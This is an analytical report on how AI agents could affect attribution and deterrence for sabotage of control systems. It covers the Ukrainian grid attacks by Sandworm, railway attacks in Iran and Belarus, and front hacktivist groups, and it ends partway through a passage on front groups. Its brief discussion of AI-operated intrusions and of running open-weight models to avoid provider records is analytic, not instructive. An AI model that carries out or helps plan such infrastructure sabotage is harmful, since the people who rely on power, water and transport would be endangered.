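# How AI agents change attribution and deterrence for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure

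## Control systems, attribution and deterrence: the basics

Cyberattacks on physical infrastructure are intrusions into the computers that run machinery in systems such as power grids, waterworks, railways and refineries. Most intruders want information or money, but a few want to make a machine stop, malfunction or break. Until recently, people carried out every step of these attacks themselves. AI agents, which are AI models that plan and take actions with software tools over many steps, can now do some of that work.

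Governments restrain attackers partly by threatening to punish them (deterrence). To carry out the threat, they have to identify who was behind an attack (attribution), and the threat only discourages people who expect to be identified. AI could weaken deterrence by making sabotage easy enough for many more people to try, or by removing the human traces that investigators follow. It could also help investigators, because a company that runs an AI model for its users can keep records of what they did with it.

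### How a control system runs a physical process

In a simple control system, a pump fills a water tank and a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the operators' target level and switches the pump on or off. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats while the plant runs. Operators watch on screens, adjust the target and take over when something looks wrong. The sensors, controllers and screens together make up an industrial control system (ICS). A power station has many such loops. In a grid or a pipeline, they are spread over hundreds of kilometres, and operators supervise them from a distant control room.

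Engineers use a wider term, operational technology (OT), for all the computers and networks that run physical equipment. NIST, the American standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. This includes building automation and transport systems. The third revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) widened its scope from industrial control systems to all OT.

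OT differs from office IT mainly in what its owners most want to prevent. People who run office IT worry about stolen files and can take a server down for an evening to update it. The OT Security Notes (2026), a summary of the NIST guide, point out that plants usually rank availability above confidentiality. Updating a controller may mean stopping the process it runs, so operators put updates off, sometimes for years. The equipment stays in service for decades, and much of it dates from a time when designers assumed that anyone on the network belonged there.

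### Why a break-in is not yet damage

Getting into an organization that runs OT is sometimes easy, but causing damage takes further work. An intruder at a utility usually lands in the office network, which handles email and billing, while the plant's controllers may be on a separate network or have no outside connection. Even this separation doesn't guarantee safety. The Stuxnet malware destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, as Nye (2017) notes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*.

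Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010 and which many attribute to the United States and Israel, also shows how much an attacker has to know about the physical process. According to Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), its makers needed hard-to-get details of the particular machines in one Iranian plant, and a test site with centrifuges of the same model, which are expensive and difficult to obtain. The paper concludes that no non-state group, and few governments, could have tested such a weapon, let alone built and used it. It also finds that insiders were the most common cause of the few known cases in which someone deliberately and successfully sabotaged an industrial control system. Process knowledge explains this finding too, because an insider, like the one behind the Maroochy water incident in Queensland in 2000, already knows how the equipment works.

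Attackers who lack that knowledge can do severe damage to a company's computers and still not affect its machinery. In August 2012 the Shamoon malware disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Executives there suspected that the attackers had also meant to sabotage the control systems for oil production but failed.

Plants also have safety systems, separate from the ordinary controllers, that shut a process down when pressure, temperature or speed passes a limit. Relief valves and fuses provide similar protection without software. An intruder may therefore cause only a shutdown, which interrupts service but leaves the equipment undamaged. Staff can often work breakers or valves by hand, provided the company has kept people who know how. Some attacks do have physical effects. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to about 225,000 customers, though only for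 hours.

The attacker cannot be sure of any of this beforehand. Nye contrasts a cyberattack with an air raid, after which the attacker can assess the bomb damage. Militaries rehearse on simulated networks, but these may leave out something that matters in the real one. The victim, too, may have little idea what the attacker intended. Rid and Buchanan observe that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

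### Which machine, which people, which sponsor

*Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2010) argues that attribution is several problems, not one. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates three: which machine the attack came from, which people carried it out, and who bears ultimate responsibility. In Lin's invented example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, is controlling her computer from another one in Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that he was having trouble with something at the San Francisco facility, but they did not discuss hacking.

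Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the gang or Russia responsible. Even perfect knowledge of the facts would not settle the question, because states have no agreed rule for cases like this. Finding the sponsor therefore takes legal and political judgment as well as evidence.

To find the machine behind an attack, investigators take an internet address from a log, ask the provider who was using it, and examine that computer for traces of the one that connected to it. The trail can end if a provider has already deleted its records, or if it crosses a border and investigators need another government's help. But attackers reuse servers to save money, which helps investigators link their operations, and renting a server leaves registration and billing records.

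To find the people behind an attack, investigators look for signs of human routine. In 2014 American prosecutors described Chinese military hackers whose systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching office hours in Shanghai. Code can also link operations. Researchers concluded that whoever wrote Stuxnet had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared modules that hardly anyone else could have had. Language gives hints too, such as the native-sounding Spanish slang in the malware Careto. Rid and Buchanan, who collect these examples, warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake.

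In the cases that Rid and Buchanan examined, the most convincing public evidence generally came from an operator's error or lack of forensic care. The man who ran the drug market Silk Road advertised it under a username that he had also posted with an email address containing his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to turn on his anonymising software. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's nickname to an online photo album, and matched a building in the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

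The sponsor is the hardest to identify from the victim's computers alone. Investigators can infer something about motive from the target, since stolen card numbers suggest criminals and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence service. For firmer evidence, they need sources outside the network, such as intercepted calls between the people who ordered the operation. The Pentagon's inquiry into Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and research networks discovered in 1998, combined digital forensics with human informants, intercepts and overhead pictures of suspected buildings, which investigators checked for newly installed communications equipment. They could name the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after combining these sources. Rid and Buchanan therefore think states with strong intelligence agencies have an advantage in attribution over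 even very good private companies.

In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant publicly worked through all three questions for an espionage group it called APT1, and few attributions get much closer to proof. It traced the traffic to blocks of addresses in Shanghai, found that most of the remote sessions used a Chinese keyboard setting, and built profiles of individual operators, though it was much less sure of their real names. The industries the group stole from matched those China had declared strategic, and a Chinese army unit in the same part of the city had the right mission, skills and size for the work. Mandiant expressed high confidence that the group belonged to the unit. As Lin recounts, it also conceded that some other well-funded, secret organisation could have been doing the same work for years just outside the unit's gates.

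Some attributions are wrong. A false flag is evidence that attackers plant to make investigators blame someone else. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), from the American research company NSI, gives the example of Russia's attack on the Winter Olympics, which the operators routed through North Korean addresses. Investigators and commentators can also make mistakes when no one has planted evidence. Many people blamed Russia for a large theft of customer data from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

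Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution is "what states make of it". It comes in degrees, and its quality depends on the skill and money a government puts in, how careful the attacker was, and how much time is available. Time is a particular problem because a government may have to decide within days in a crisis, while careful forensic work can take months.

### Findings, accusations and charges

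Knowing who carried out an attack is different from naming them publicly, and a public attribution can take several forms. Mandiant's report was a technical finding that set out evidence for other specialists to check and committed no government to anything.

A public accusation is a political act and may come with no evidence. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Shamoon attack in a speech and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, though Panetta had not connected the two and offered no evidence of a connection.

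A criminal charge goes further because it names individuals and commits prosecutors to proving specific acts if the accused ever appear in court. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the army unit that Mandiant had named. The indictment listed victims, dates and stolen files, but it gave less forensic detail than Mandiant's report had 15 months earlier. An accusation with more legal weight does not necessarily come with more public evidence.

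Governments hold back evidence because it can expose their sources. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, American officials at first withheld their best evidence, and many technical experts doubted them. The doubts eased after a leak suggested that the United States had been inside North Korean networks, but the leak cost the United States a sensitive source. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff therefore treats the decision to go public as a separate question, and observes that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant cyber activity has been attributed.

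This leaves room for deniability, a sponsor's ability to reject responsibility without being shown to lie. Not every attacker wants it. The Syrian Electronic Army, for example, put its logo on the websites it broke into. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) uses this case to show that the attribution problem disappears when the attacker claims credit. A state may also want something in between. Nye suggests that some governments leave clues on purpose, so that the victim understands the message but the government can still officially deny responsibility.

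Exposure can disrupt attackers even when no punishment follows. APT1's activity stopped for 41 days after Mandiant's report and stayed below normal for months. The operators of Careto dismantled their operation within an hour of publication. But both groups were spies with ongoing operations to protect, and a saboteur who has already damaged the equipment has less to lose from being exposed.

### Punishment and denial

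Deterrence means dissuading people from an act by convincing them that they can expect to lose more than they gain. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation or other penalties, such as sanctions, prosecution, a cyberattack in return or military force. Deterrence by denial makes success unlikely or of little use, for instance through better defences, spare transformers and crews who can restore service quickly.

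Deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, because sanctioning the wrong party lets the guilty one go free and gives an innocent one a grievance. Nye calls deterrence by denial "indifferent to attribution", since a good lock works just as well against a burglar who is never identified. He mentions one unusual form of punishment that doesn't need attribution either. A victim who publishes the attacker's code, so that everyone can patch against it, destroys an expensive weapon without knowing whose it was. Nye also counts economic ties and norms as broader influences. Economic ties can make an attack hurt the attacker too, even if nobody identifies them. Norms work through reputation, so they need some attribution.

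However, the victim's government can punish an attacker based on secret intelligence, without courtroom proof, though it may still have to persuade its public. The attacker cannot know how much the other side has found out. Lin argues that without this risk of exposure, deterrence in cyberspace would be impossible.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* uses a mathematical game to model several potential attackers and one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect that attacker more after any incident and the others less. The others then have less reason to fear retaliation, so they attack more as well. By this logic, a tool that emboldens one group of attackers also emboldens groups that don't use it.

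The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* adds that a defender may deter better by failing to detect attacks it could never attribute, because the attacks it does detect are then easier to attribute and retaliation becomes more attractive. This may hold for some kinds of spying, but it is of little use to a utility, because a blackout cannot go unnoticed.

Correctly identifying the attacker may not be enough to decide how to retaliate. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that cyber operations run through several stages, serve several purposes and have indirect effects, which makes it hard to judge how culpable the attacker is. Retaliation has to be timely, clear and proportionate, and it is hard to choose a proportionate response to a power cut that might have been an accident.

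*Tipping the Scales* (2015), by Jon Lindsay, is less gloomy, arguing that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." Rid and Buchanan's account helps explain why that could be true. Governments spend more money and political capital on finding the culprit when the damage is worse, and an elaborate operation gives the attacker more chances to make the one mistake that investigators need. Lindsay still expected increasingly sophisticated adversaries to keep attacking a grey zone of important but not supremely important targets. A regional water company or a heating plant might well fall into that zone.

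Deterrence may also not be the right frame. Lindsay's later book, *Age of Deception* (2025), treats cybersecurity as "secret statecraft". Healey (2026), reviewing the book in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, recalls the same argument at the Pentagon in 1998, over whether cyber operations belonged with intelligence or with warfighting. The US military has alternated between the two answers since. Governments expect one another to spy and mostly tolerate it. If they come to see sabotage the same way, knowing the culprit will matter less because they will be less inclined to respond.

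### From human-run to AI-operated attacks

People use "AI attack" for very different things. In a human-run attack, people pick the target, write or buy the code and direct the operation. In an AI-assisted attack, people still decide and act, but use AI to write code, research the equipment or translate. In an AI-operated attack, an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, regardless of who set its goal. These categories lie on a continuous scale, and a single operation can move along it. For instance, an agent might find the way into a network before a human engineer takes over to attack the controllers.

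The scale describes who makes the choices along the way, which is a separate matter from who is to blame. If George had handed the job to an agent, the question about Sergey and Ivan would be the same. The search for the people would change, because an agent can work through lunch and write in any language, so some of the clues that led to Shanghai might never appear. Other clues might replace them. If George used a commercial model, the company that runs it (the model provider) may have a record of his instructions, but if he downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on his own machine, its maker would not see them.

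Whether AI changes attribution and deterrence for attacks on infrastructure therefore depends on three questions, and their answers could easily differ. The first is how much less money, time and expertise an attacker needs, and whether the saving extends to causing physical damage or only to breaking in. The second is traceability, meaning whether investigators can still get from the damaged machine to the attackers and their sponsor, how quickly, and with what confidence. The third is deniability, which depends on what investigators can then show to others. An attacker who relies on a commercial model might save months of work but leave a complete record with the provider, making the attack both easier and traceable. A government might trace an attack but keep the proof secret, leaving the sponsor free to deny it. Reducing the resources an attacker needs strains deterrence by denial, which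 works by making attempts difficult or futile. Losing traceability would weaken deterrence by punishment, however strong the defences are.

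## The Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015 and 2016

A hacking group called Sandworm, which several governments identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence, cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. People did all the work in both attacks, and investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of how long the attacks took and how little lasting damage they did. Governments later imposed sanctions on the unit and charged six of its officers. The two blackouts show what it took to sabotage a power grid before AI agents existed, and whether exposure deterred the attackers from trying again.

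### Western Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors and disconnected dozens of substations, which change voltage and route power to districts. About 230,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The intruders also wrecked computers and communications equipment to slow the repair.

The most detailed early account of the 2015 attack was *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, which trains security staff, and E-ISAC, through which North American electricity companies share information about threats. According to the report, the attack was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power cuts, but it had little effect on the national grid. The political scientist Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, puts the lost electricity at about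 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily consumption. Only a few local news outlets covered the attack, none on the front page.

Maschmeyer dates the start of the operation to May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. The group took about five months to get from the companies' office networks to their control systems, and another 14 to learn how to run them. SANS and E-ISAC estimate six months or more, but only for the time the intruders could have spent studying the networks from inside. Lee and Conway write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that about 20 people worked for 45 minutes on the day of the attack. Both helped investigate the attack and co-wrote the 2016 analysis. Lee now runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems.

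So the group spent most of its effort learning about the companies. SANS and E-ISAC rated its patient study of them and its coordination of several sites at once above its tools and technical expertise. Malware helped the intruders get in and delayed the repair, but the intruders caused the blackout by operating the controls themselves, using functions that the companies' own operators use every day.

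The long stay also gave the defenders time to find the intruders. Maschmeyer reports that all the affected companies noticed the intrusion months before the blackout, but none reported it or acted on it. On this account, the group succeeded more through luck than stealth.

The blackout was short because staff switched to manual control. Lee and Conway credit operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand, as they would after a lightning strike. They think calling this a defensive success is a mistake. The companies went without their automation for almost a year.

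### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, Sandworm switched off a transmission substation north of Kyiv, and the city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that hour. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, had learned from the previous year's attack, so it quickly switched to manual control and restored full power in 75 minutes. Most businesses were closed and most people were asleep, and the Ukrainian press barely covered the outage.

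In the 2016 attack, malware did the switching. Dragos calls it Crashoverride, and the Slovak security company ESET calls it Industroyer. Lee and Conway describe it as human expertise turned into code. They say it did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes, and that the group could have used it on any transmission substation in the world with the same equipment. They think this mattered more than people realised at the time.

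Preparation took longer, however. Maschmeyer counts a further twelve months of work after the first blackout, for a total of 31 months since the spring of 2014. The group had moved work from the day of the attack to the year before it. That is worthwhile only for attackers who use the software repeatedly, and no public record shows Sandworm trying it on the grid again until April 2022.

The Dragos researcher Joe Slowik re-examined the Kyiv attack and concluded that the attackers had hoped for wider outages and a destructive event, SecurityWeek reported. Most analysts had at first seen it as another attempt to interrupt the supply. Dragos describes the power cut as an initial step. In the final phase, the attackers tried to disable the equipment that protects a substation from dangerous conditions, which could have allowed physical destruction.

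That attempt failed because of a basic mistake that the hackers had not caught in 31 months of preparation. The Ukrainian security specialist Volodymyr Styran told Maschmeyer that the hackers are "just people" who "screwed it up at some point".

Slowik inferred the attackers' intention from what the software tried to do, and Dragos calls it only the most likely one. Even if the attempt had worked, the damage might have stayed local. In an earlier report that Maschmeyer quotes, Dragos estimated that a coordinated attack on several sites could cause a few days of outages, but that using the more advanced technique to damage equipment "would be very difficult to do at scale".

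### Less work per attack by 2022

In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm tried a new version of the Kyiv malware on a Ukrainian utility. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped it. The group tried again in October with a different method. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the security firm Mandiant's investigation of the October attack. On 10 October, the day Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, the attackers probably switched off substations through the victim's own control software. The investigators think the group may have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months, and may have had it ready three weeks before using it, waiting for the right moment.

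The two months can't be compared directly with the 19 and 31 months because the figures measure different things. The two months run from when the intruders reached the control system to when they had a way of misusing it. The intruders had been in the victim's network since June at the latest, and nobody knows how they got in. The attack was also simpler. Proska and colleagues note that the 2015 and 2016 attacks each combined several kinds of disruption inside the control network, whereas in October 2022 the group just sent unauthorised commands there and used its data-wiping malware only on the office network.

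The group's experience explains much of the rest. It had already worked with the same brand of control software in 2016, and Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, thinks the group very unlikely to have succeeded in 2022 without what it learned in the earlier attacks. An insider may also have helped, though Maschmeyer stresses that this is speculation.

The October attack may not have cut anyone's power. Mandiant says it caused an unscheduled outage, but Victor Zhora, who took part in the investigation as head of Ukraine's communications security agency, told Maschmeyer it was unclear whether the hackers or the missiles had caused the outage. Any outage the hackers did cause was too small to measure against the damage from the missiles.

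So the work per attack fell before AI agents were involved, at least for an experienced group that attacked familiar equipment and accepted a narrower effect. A newcomer in 2022 would still have needed years of learning. That learning is the main burden an AI agent would have to reduce, and researchers have begun to measure in laboratory tests how much agents can reduce it.

Maschmeyer has a more general explanation for why these attacks took so much effort. Attackers want speed, strong effects and control, but improving one or two of these usually means giving up some of the rest. The main example is the NotPetya malware, which Sandworm released in June 2017. It took only six months to prepare, disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reduced the country's GDP that year by about 0.5 percent. But it also spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company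 Rosneft.

More skill or help from an insider eases these trade-offs. In March 2022, hackers cut off more than 80 percent of the internet provider UKRTelecom's customers for almost a day after only about a month of preparation. They had the login details of an employee in Russian-occupied territory, and Maschmeyer doubts that the employee gave them up willingly. An attacker who can bribe or capture an insider can shorten the preparation without AI.

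### From a malware match to named officers

Researchers knew about Sandworm before the first blackout. The American firm iSight Partners, later part of Mandiant, found the group in 2014 and named it after references to the novel *Dune* in the group's code. In October that year, the firm warned that the group was targeting energy companies.

Shortly after the December 2015 blackout, Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services. In early January 2016, about two weeks after the attack, iSight linked it to Sandworm because the attackers had used a version of BlackEnergy, malware that researchers associated with the group. This link did not establish who the group worked for. SANS and E-ISAC published far more technical detail in March but chose not to attribute the attack, reasoning that defenders could learn from it without knowing who was responsible.

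For the Kyiv attack, the same step took six months. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, released in June 2017, stated with high confidence that the attackers had direct ties to Sandworm. In October 2018, ESET published what it called the first evidence connecting the Kyiv malware to NotPetya. Several governments had already blamed Russia for NotPetya, so this link also strengthened the case against Russia for the Kyiv attack. *Industroyer*, a case file from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists ESET's publication among its sources on the attack.

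Those governments had responded much faster to NotPetya than to the blackouts. Leaders in Ukraine, the United States, Britain and Australia condemned Russia for it, and by March 2018, less than nine months after the attack, Washington had imposed sanctions. Three of NotPetya's victims, including an American drug company and a Pennsylvania hospital network, lost nearly $1 billion between them. The first blackout had interrupted power for a few hours in a country outside both NATO and the EU. This difference fits Rid and Buchanan's observation that governments put more into finding the culprit when the damage is worse. The blackouts also fall in the grey zone where Lindsay expected attacks to continue.

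On 30 July 2020, more than four and a half years after the first blackout, the EU imposed sanctions that cited the grid attacks. They were its first sanctions over cyberattacks, and covered six people and three organisations. According to *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the measures were a travel ban, an asset freeze and a ban on anyone in the EU giving money to those sanctioned.

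One of the three organisations was the Main Centre for Special Technologies, or Unit 74455, part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Alston & Bird's *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime*, a law firm's summary, says that the EU listed the centre over both grid attacks and NotPetya, and described it as closely linked to Sandworm. The list also included four GRU agents, but The Moscow Times (2020) reported that they were there for trying to break into the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, so the EU had named no individuals for the blackouts.

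In October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 by name. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, prosecutors blamed the officers and their co-conspirators for the grid attacks, NotPetya, the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics and several other operations between 2015 and 2019. All six were living in Russia when they were indicted, and the charges have not been proven in court.

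The case against the six officers is much more specific about NotPetya than about the grid attacks. Prosecutors charged them all with conspiracy over the whole campaign, but also summarised what each had allegedly done. Only Pavel Frolov's summary mentions malware from the grid attacks. Prosecutors allege that he helped to develop KillDisk, which the U.S. Department of Justice says caused a blackout. SANS and E-ISAC had concluded in 2016 that KillDisk could not have caused the outage, and that the attackers used such tools only to enable the attack or delay the repair. The summaries do not identify anyone who wrote the Kyiv malware, or any of the 20 or so people who operated the controls in the 2015 attack.

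Other specialists can check only part of this evidence. Those with malware samples can compare them, as ESET did to link the Kyiv attack to NotPetya, but identifying which officer wrote each component requires other sources. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked Ukrainian, Georgian, South Korean and New Zealand authorities, Britain's intelligence services, and companies including Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, but did not say what each had contributed.

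Sandworm also made attribution easier by using tools that researchers could recognise. If the indictment is right, the same unit left a false trail to North Korea when it attacked the Winter Olympics, yet none of these accounts describes a false flag in the grid attacks. Even so, it took nearly five years after the first blackout to name individuals.

### What the unit did after the charges

Both the EU and the United States hoped that naming the attackers would affect them. The EEAS describes sanctions as a way to "prevent, deter and respond to" malicious cyber activity. FBI deputy director David Bowdich said the indictment showed that the bureau could identify such attackers and impose consequences on them.

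But Sandworm kept attacking. After the two operations against the grid in 2022, it knocked out the mobile phone company Kyivstar in December 2023, cutting off millions of customers. Mandiant's *APT44* (2024), titled with the firm's name for the group, still classed it as a persistent and severe threat to governments and infrastructure operators worldwide. Roncone, Black and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Unearthing APT44* that no other Russian government-backed cyber group had played a more central role in the war. Some investigators also suspect Sandworm of the attack on Polish energy plants in December 2025.

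Mandiant has also linked the group to several supposedly independent hacktivist personas. According to SecurityWeek, one of them, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, posted videos in January 2024 that showed it manipulating operators' screens at water utilities in Poland and the United States. In March it claimed to have disrupted a hydroelectric plant in France. A persona like this lets a state publicise an attack and still deny it. The GRU had already used a front called Cyber Berkut against Ukraine's 2014 election, so exposure in 2020 can't be the whole reason for the tactic.

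This record shows that naming the unit didn't stop it. It is harder to test whether Sandworm would have done even more if nobody had named it, because outsiders can't see the attacks it considered and dropped.

Some of its behaviour does look like restraint. Russian-backed groups have used more than 20 kinds of data-wiping malware against Ukraine since 2022, and none of it spread out of control as NotPetya had. Maschmeyer considers this deliberate, and had earlier counted the sanctions and the indictment among NotPetya's unforeseen consequences. Those punishments don't explain the restraint well, though, because Sandworm's next major malware, BadRabbit, already spread in a more controlled way in October 2017, before the United States had imposed sanctions over NotPetya or charged anyone. The damage NotPetya did to Rosneft may have been enough to make the group more careful.

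There is no public record of Sandworm causing a blackout outside Ukraine, although Dragos notes that it targeted infrastructure companies in the United States and Europe as early as 2014. Fear of retaliation could explain the lack of blackouts elsewhere, but so could having no reason to cause one. The pattern existed long before the sanctions and charges of 2020.

Naming might have made a visible difference only in the sixteen months between the indictment and Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The group had taken longer than that to prepare the 2015 attack, so a lull of that length would have meant little. Once Russia was at war and facing much broader sanctions, charges against six officers can hardly have done much more to discourage another attack. The operations of 2022 and 2023 therefore show that naming did not restrain the unit in wartime, but they are weaker evidence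 of what it might do in peacetime.

Better defences explain why Ukraine has avoided worse attacks at least as well as fear of punishment does. Maschmeyer sees a strong case that the main reason is the almost ten years of practice its defenders had. They took up to six hours to restore power in 2015 and 75 minutes in 2016, and the government says they stopped the attack in April 2022.

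## Attacks on railways in Iran, Belarus, Poland and Ukraine

Attackers can seriously disrupt a railway without interfering with its trains by targeting the ordinary IT that runs ticket sales, station displays and back offices. The signals, points and emergency stops that control train movement are operational technology (OT), and tampering with them can cause a crash. In Iran in 2021, Belarus in 2022 and Ukraine in 2025, attackers mostly hit IT. In Poland in 2023, attackers stopped trains, in what was probably the cheapest of the four attacks.

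Across the four cases, two groups claimed responsibility for attacks, while another group that investigators suspected stayed silent. People were quick to suspect foreign governments.

### Iran, July 2021

On 9 July 2021, display boards at stations across Iran announced long delays due to cyberattacks and gave passengers a number to call for more information. The number belonged to the office of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day the transport ministry's websites went down. The hackers had also erased data on the railway's computers and locked staff out of them.

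Accounts of the effect on trains differ. SentinelLabs, the research arm of an American security company, wrote that the attack paralysed the train system, and The Record's *Cyber attack on Iranian railway was a wiper incident, not ransomware* reported cancellations and delays across the country. USIP's *Israel-Iran Cyber War, Gas Station Attack*, from an American institute that studies conflict, describes chaos at stations caused by fake messages about cancellations. None of the three mentions tampering with signals or says how long trains were delayed. Check Point Research's *EvilPlayout Attack Against Iran's State Broadcaster* reports that staff had to update the timetables by hand at every station, so the loss of office computers might have been enough to delay trains.

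A previously unknown group called Predatory Sparrow quickly claimed the attack. SentinelLabs examined the malware and could not tie it to any known group. Five weeks after the attack, Check Point Research's *Indra* (2021) named a different group, which called itself Indra. The Israeli company had found earlier versions of the same malware in attacks on Syrian businesses in 2019 and 2020. Indra had boasted about those attacks on social media and put its name on the victims' screens and in the code. It said it was fighting the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Check Point Research had seen no sign that anyone else had ever used the malware.

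Indra had not claimed the railway attack, and its accounts had been silent since about November 2020. The researchers thought it might have kept quiet because attacking the Iranian state was more serious than attacking private companies in Syria. The silence came too late to keep the group anonymous. "Anonymity is a one-way street", they wrote, because investigators can compare a group's later work with the early work it publicised.

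The matching malware is good evidence that the same people, or people who shared code with them, attacked both Syria and Iran. Check Point Research also thought it unlikely that a state ran Indra, judging by the quality of its tools, its methods and its presence on social media. That inference is weaker, since a government can also use mediocre tools and open a Twitter account. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, also relies on similar code but suggests a different kind of sponsor. It lists Indra as partly overlapping with Predatory Sparrow because their code is similar, and thinks Predatory Sparrow's skill points to a government or military. Its evidence for a link to Israel is third-hand, since it cites *Wired*, which cites *The New York Times*, which cites American defence sources.

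Iran's government never accepted the activist explanation. In October 2021, after hackers disrupted petrol stations and displayed the same phone number, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation said the incident resembled the railway attack and a 2020 attack on a port. The government blamed Israel and the United States for all three.

The initial attribution to Israel may have had deadly consequences. The New Arab's *Hacker group behind cyberattack on Iran's train system* reported that it led Tehran to attack an Israeli-owned ship a few weeks later. Cluley's *Indra hacking group blamed for attack on Iranian railway system* mentions only reports that a drone attack on an Israeli-operated tanker, which killed two crew members, might have been retaliation. Cluley's version is easier to defend, because Iran and Israel were already attacking each other's ships and Iran had other reasons to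 strike. But the ship attack came before Check Point Research published its findings. If it was retaliation, and the researchers were right about Indra, Iran punished a country that had not ordered the railway attack. None of these accounts mentions an arrest or a charge over the cyberattack.

### Belarus, January 2022

The second group, the Cyber Partisans, wanted its attack to be known. On 24 January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it announced that it had encrypted some of the Belarusian railway's servers, databases and workstations. The railway was carrying Russian troops into Belarus. According to The Record's *Cyber Partisans hacktivists claim credit for cyberattack on Belarusian Railways*, the group offered to hand over the decryption keys if Belarus released the 50 political prisoners most in need of medical help and the Russian troops left the country.

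In a statement reproduced in Global Voices' *Belarusian cyberactivists claim railway system hack to protest Russian troop movements* (2022), the group said it had left automation and security systems alone to avoid emergencies. The attack did stop online ticket sales. NDTV reported that the group told reporters it had not meant to disturb ordinary passengers and was trying to fix this. The railway blamed unspecified "technical reasons", and the authorities would not comment.

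It is less clear whether the January attack stopped any trains. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2023) describes long ticket queues and trains at a standstill in several cities, citing railway employees and social media posts. A second attack in late February, days after the invasion began, may have gone further. Sergei Voitehowich, a former railway employee who helped run an online forum for railway workers, told Fortune (2022) that hackers had damaged a traffic control system and disrupted trains, especially at a junction between Minsk and Orsha. The railway had already restored that system, but people still couldn't buy tickets. If Voitehowich was right, the group had gone from attacking office computers to disrupting train movement within five weeks, despite its earlier concern about safety. But he no longer worked for the railway, and the railway's explanation in January had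 been too vague to check his account against.

The attack didn't achieve its larger aim. The Russian troops stayed, and some of them invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

The Cyber Partisans could easily have proved their claim to the attack by producing the decryption keys, which only someone involved should have had. Predatory Sparrow's announcement did not offer that kind of proof. The keys would not have shown whether anyone was paying or directing the Cyber Partisans. The group described itself as having 20 to 30 members from Belarus's IT community and said it had formed during the protests against President Alexander Lukashenko.

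### Independent group, front or partner

A self-declared activist group may be independent. It may also be a front, a name that a state's own hackers use to hide. Or it may be a partner, a group whose members have their own interests but do some work for a state.

The Cyber Partisans look independent. They had a consistent cause, asked for things that their members plausibly wanted, and at first tried to avoid accidents. A careful intelligence service could imitate all of this, but it would have to do so for a long time. Many front groups are less elaborate and appear just before or after an attack, with no history.

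An attack on the Los Angeles transit agency, LA Metro, in March 2026 seems to have involved a front of this kind. A new group called Ababil of Minab, named after an Iranian city where an attack on a school had killed more than 175 teachers and children, said it had stolen the agency's data and destroyed its systems. Route Fifty's *Israeli researchers link Iran government to LA Metro cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Israeli security company Gambit concluded in May that the group was a cover for Black Shadow, hackers who work for Iran's intelligence ministry. According to Security Affairs, Gambit connected the operation to infrastructure that researchers had linked to Black Shadow, and Israel's cyber directorate had attributed earlier Black Shadow activity to the ministry.

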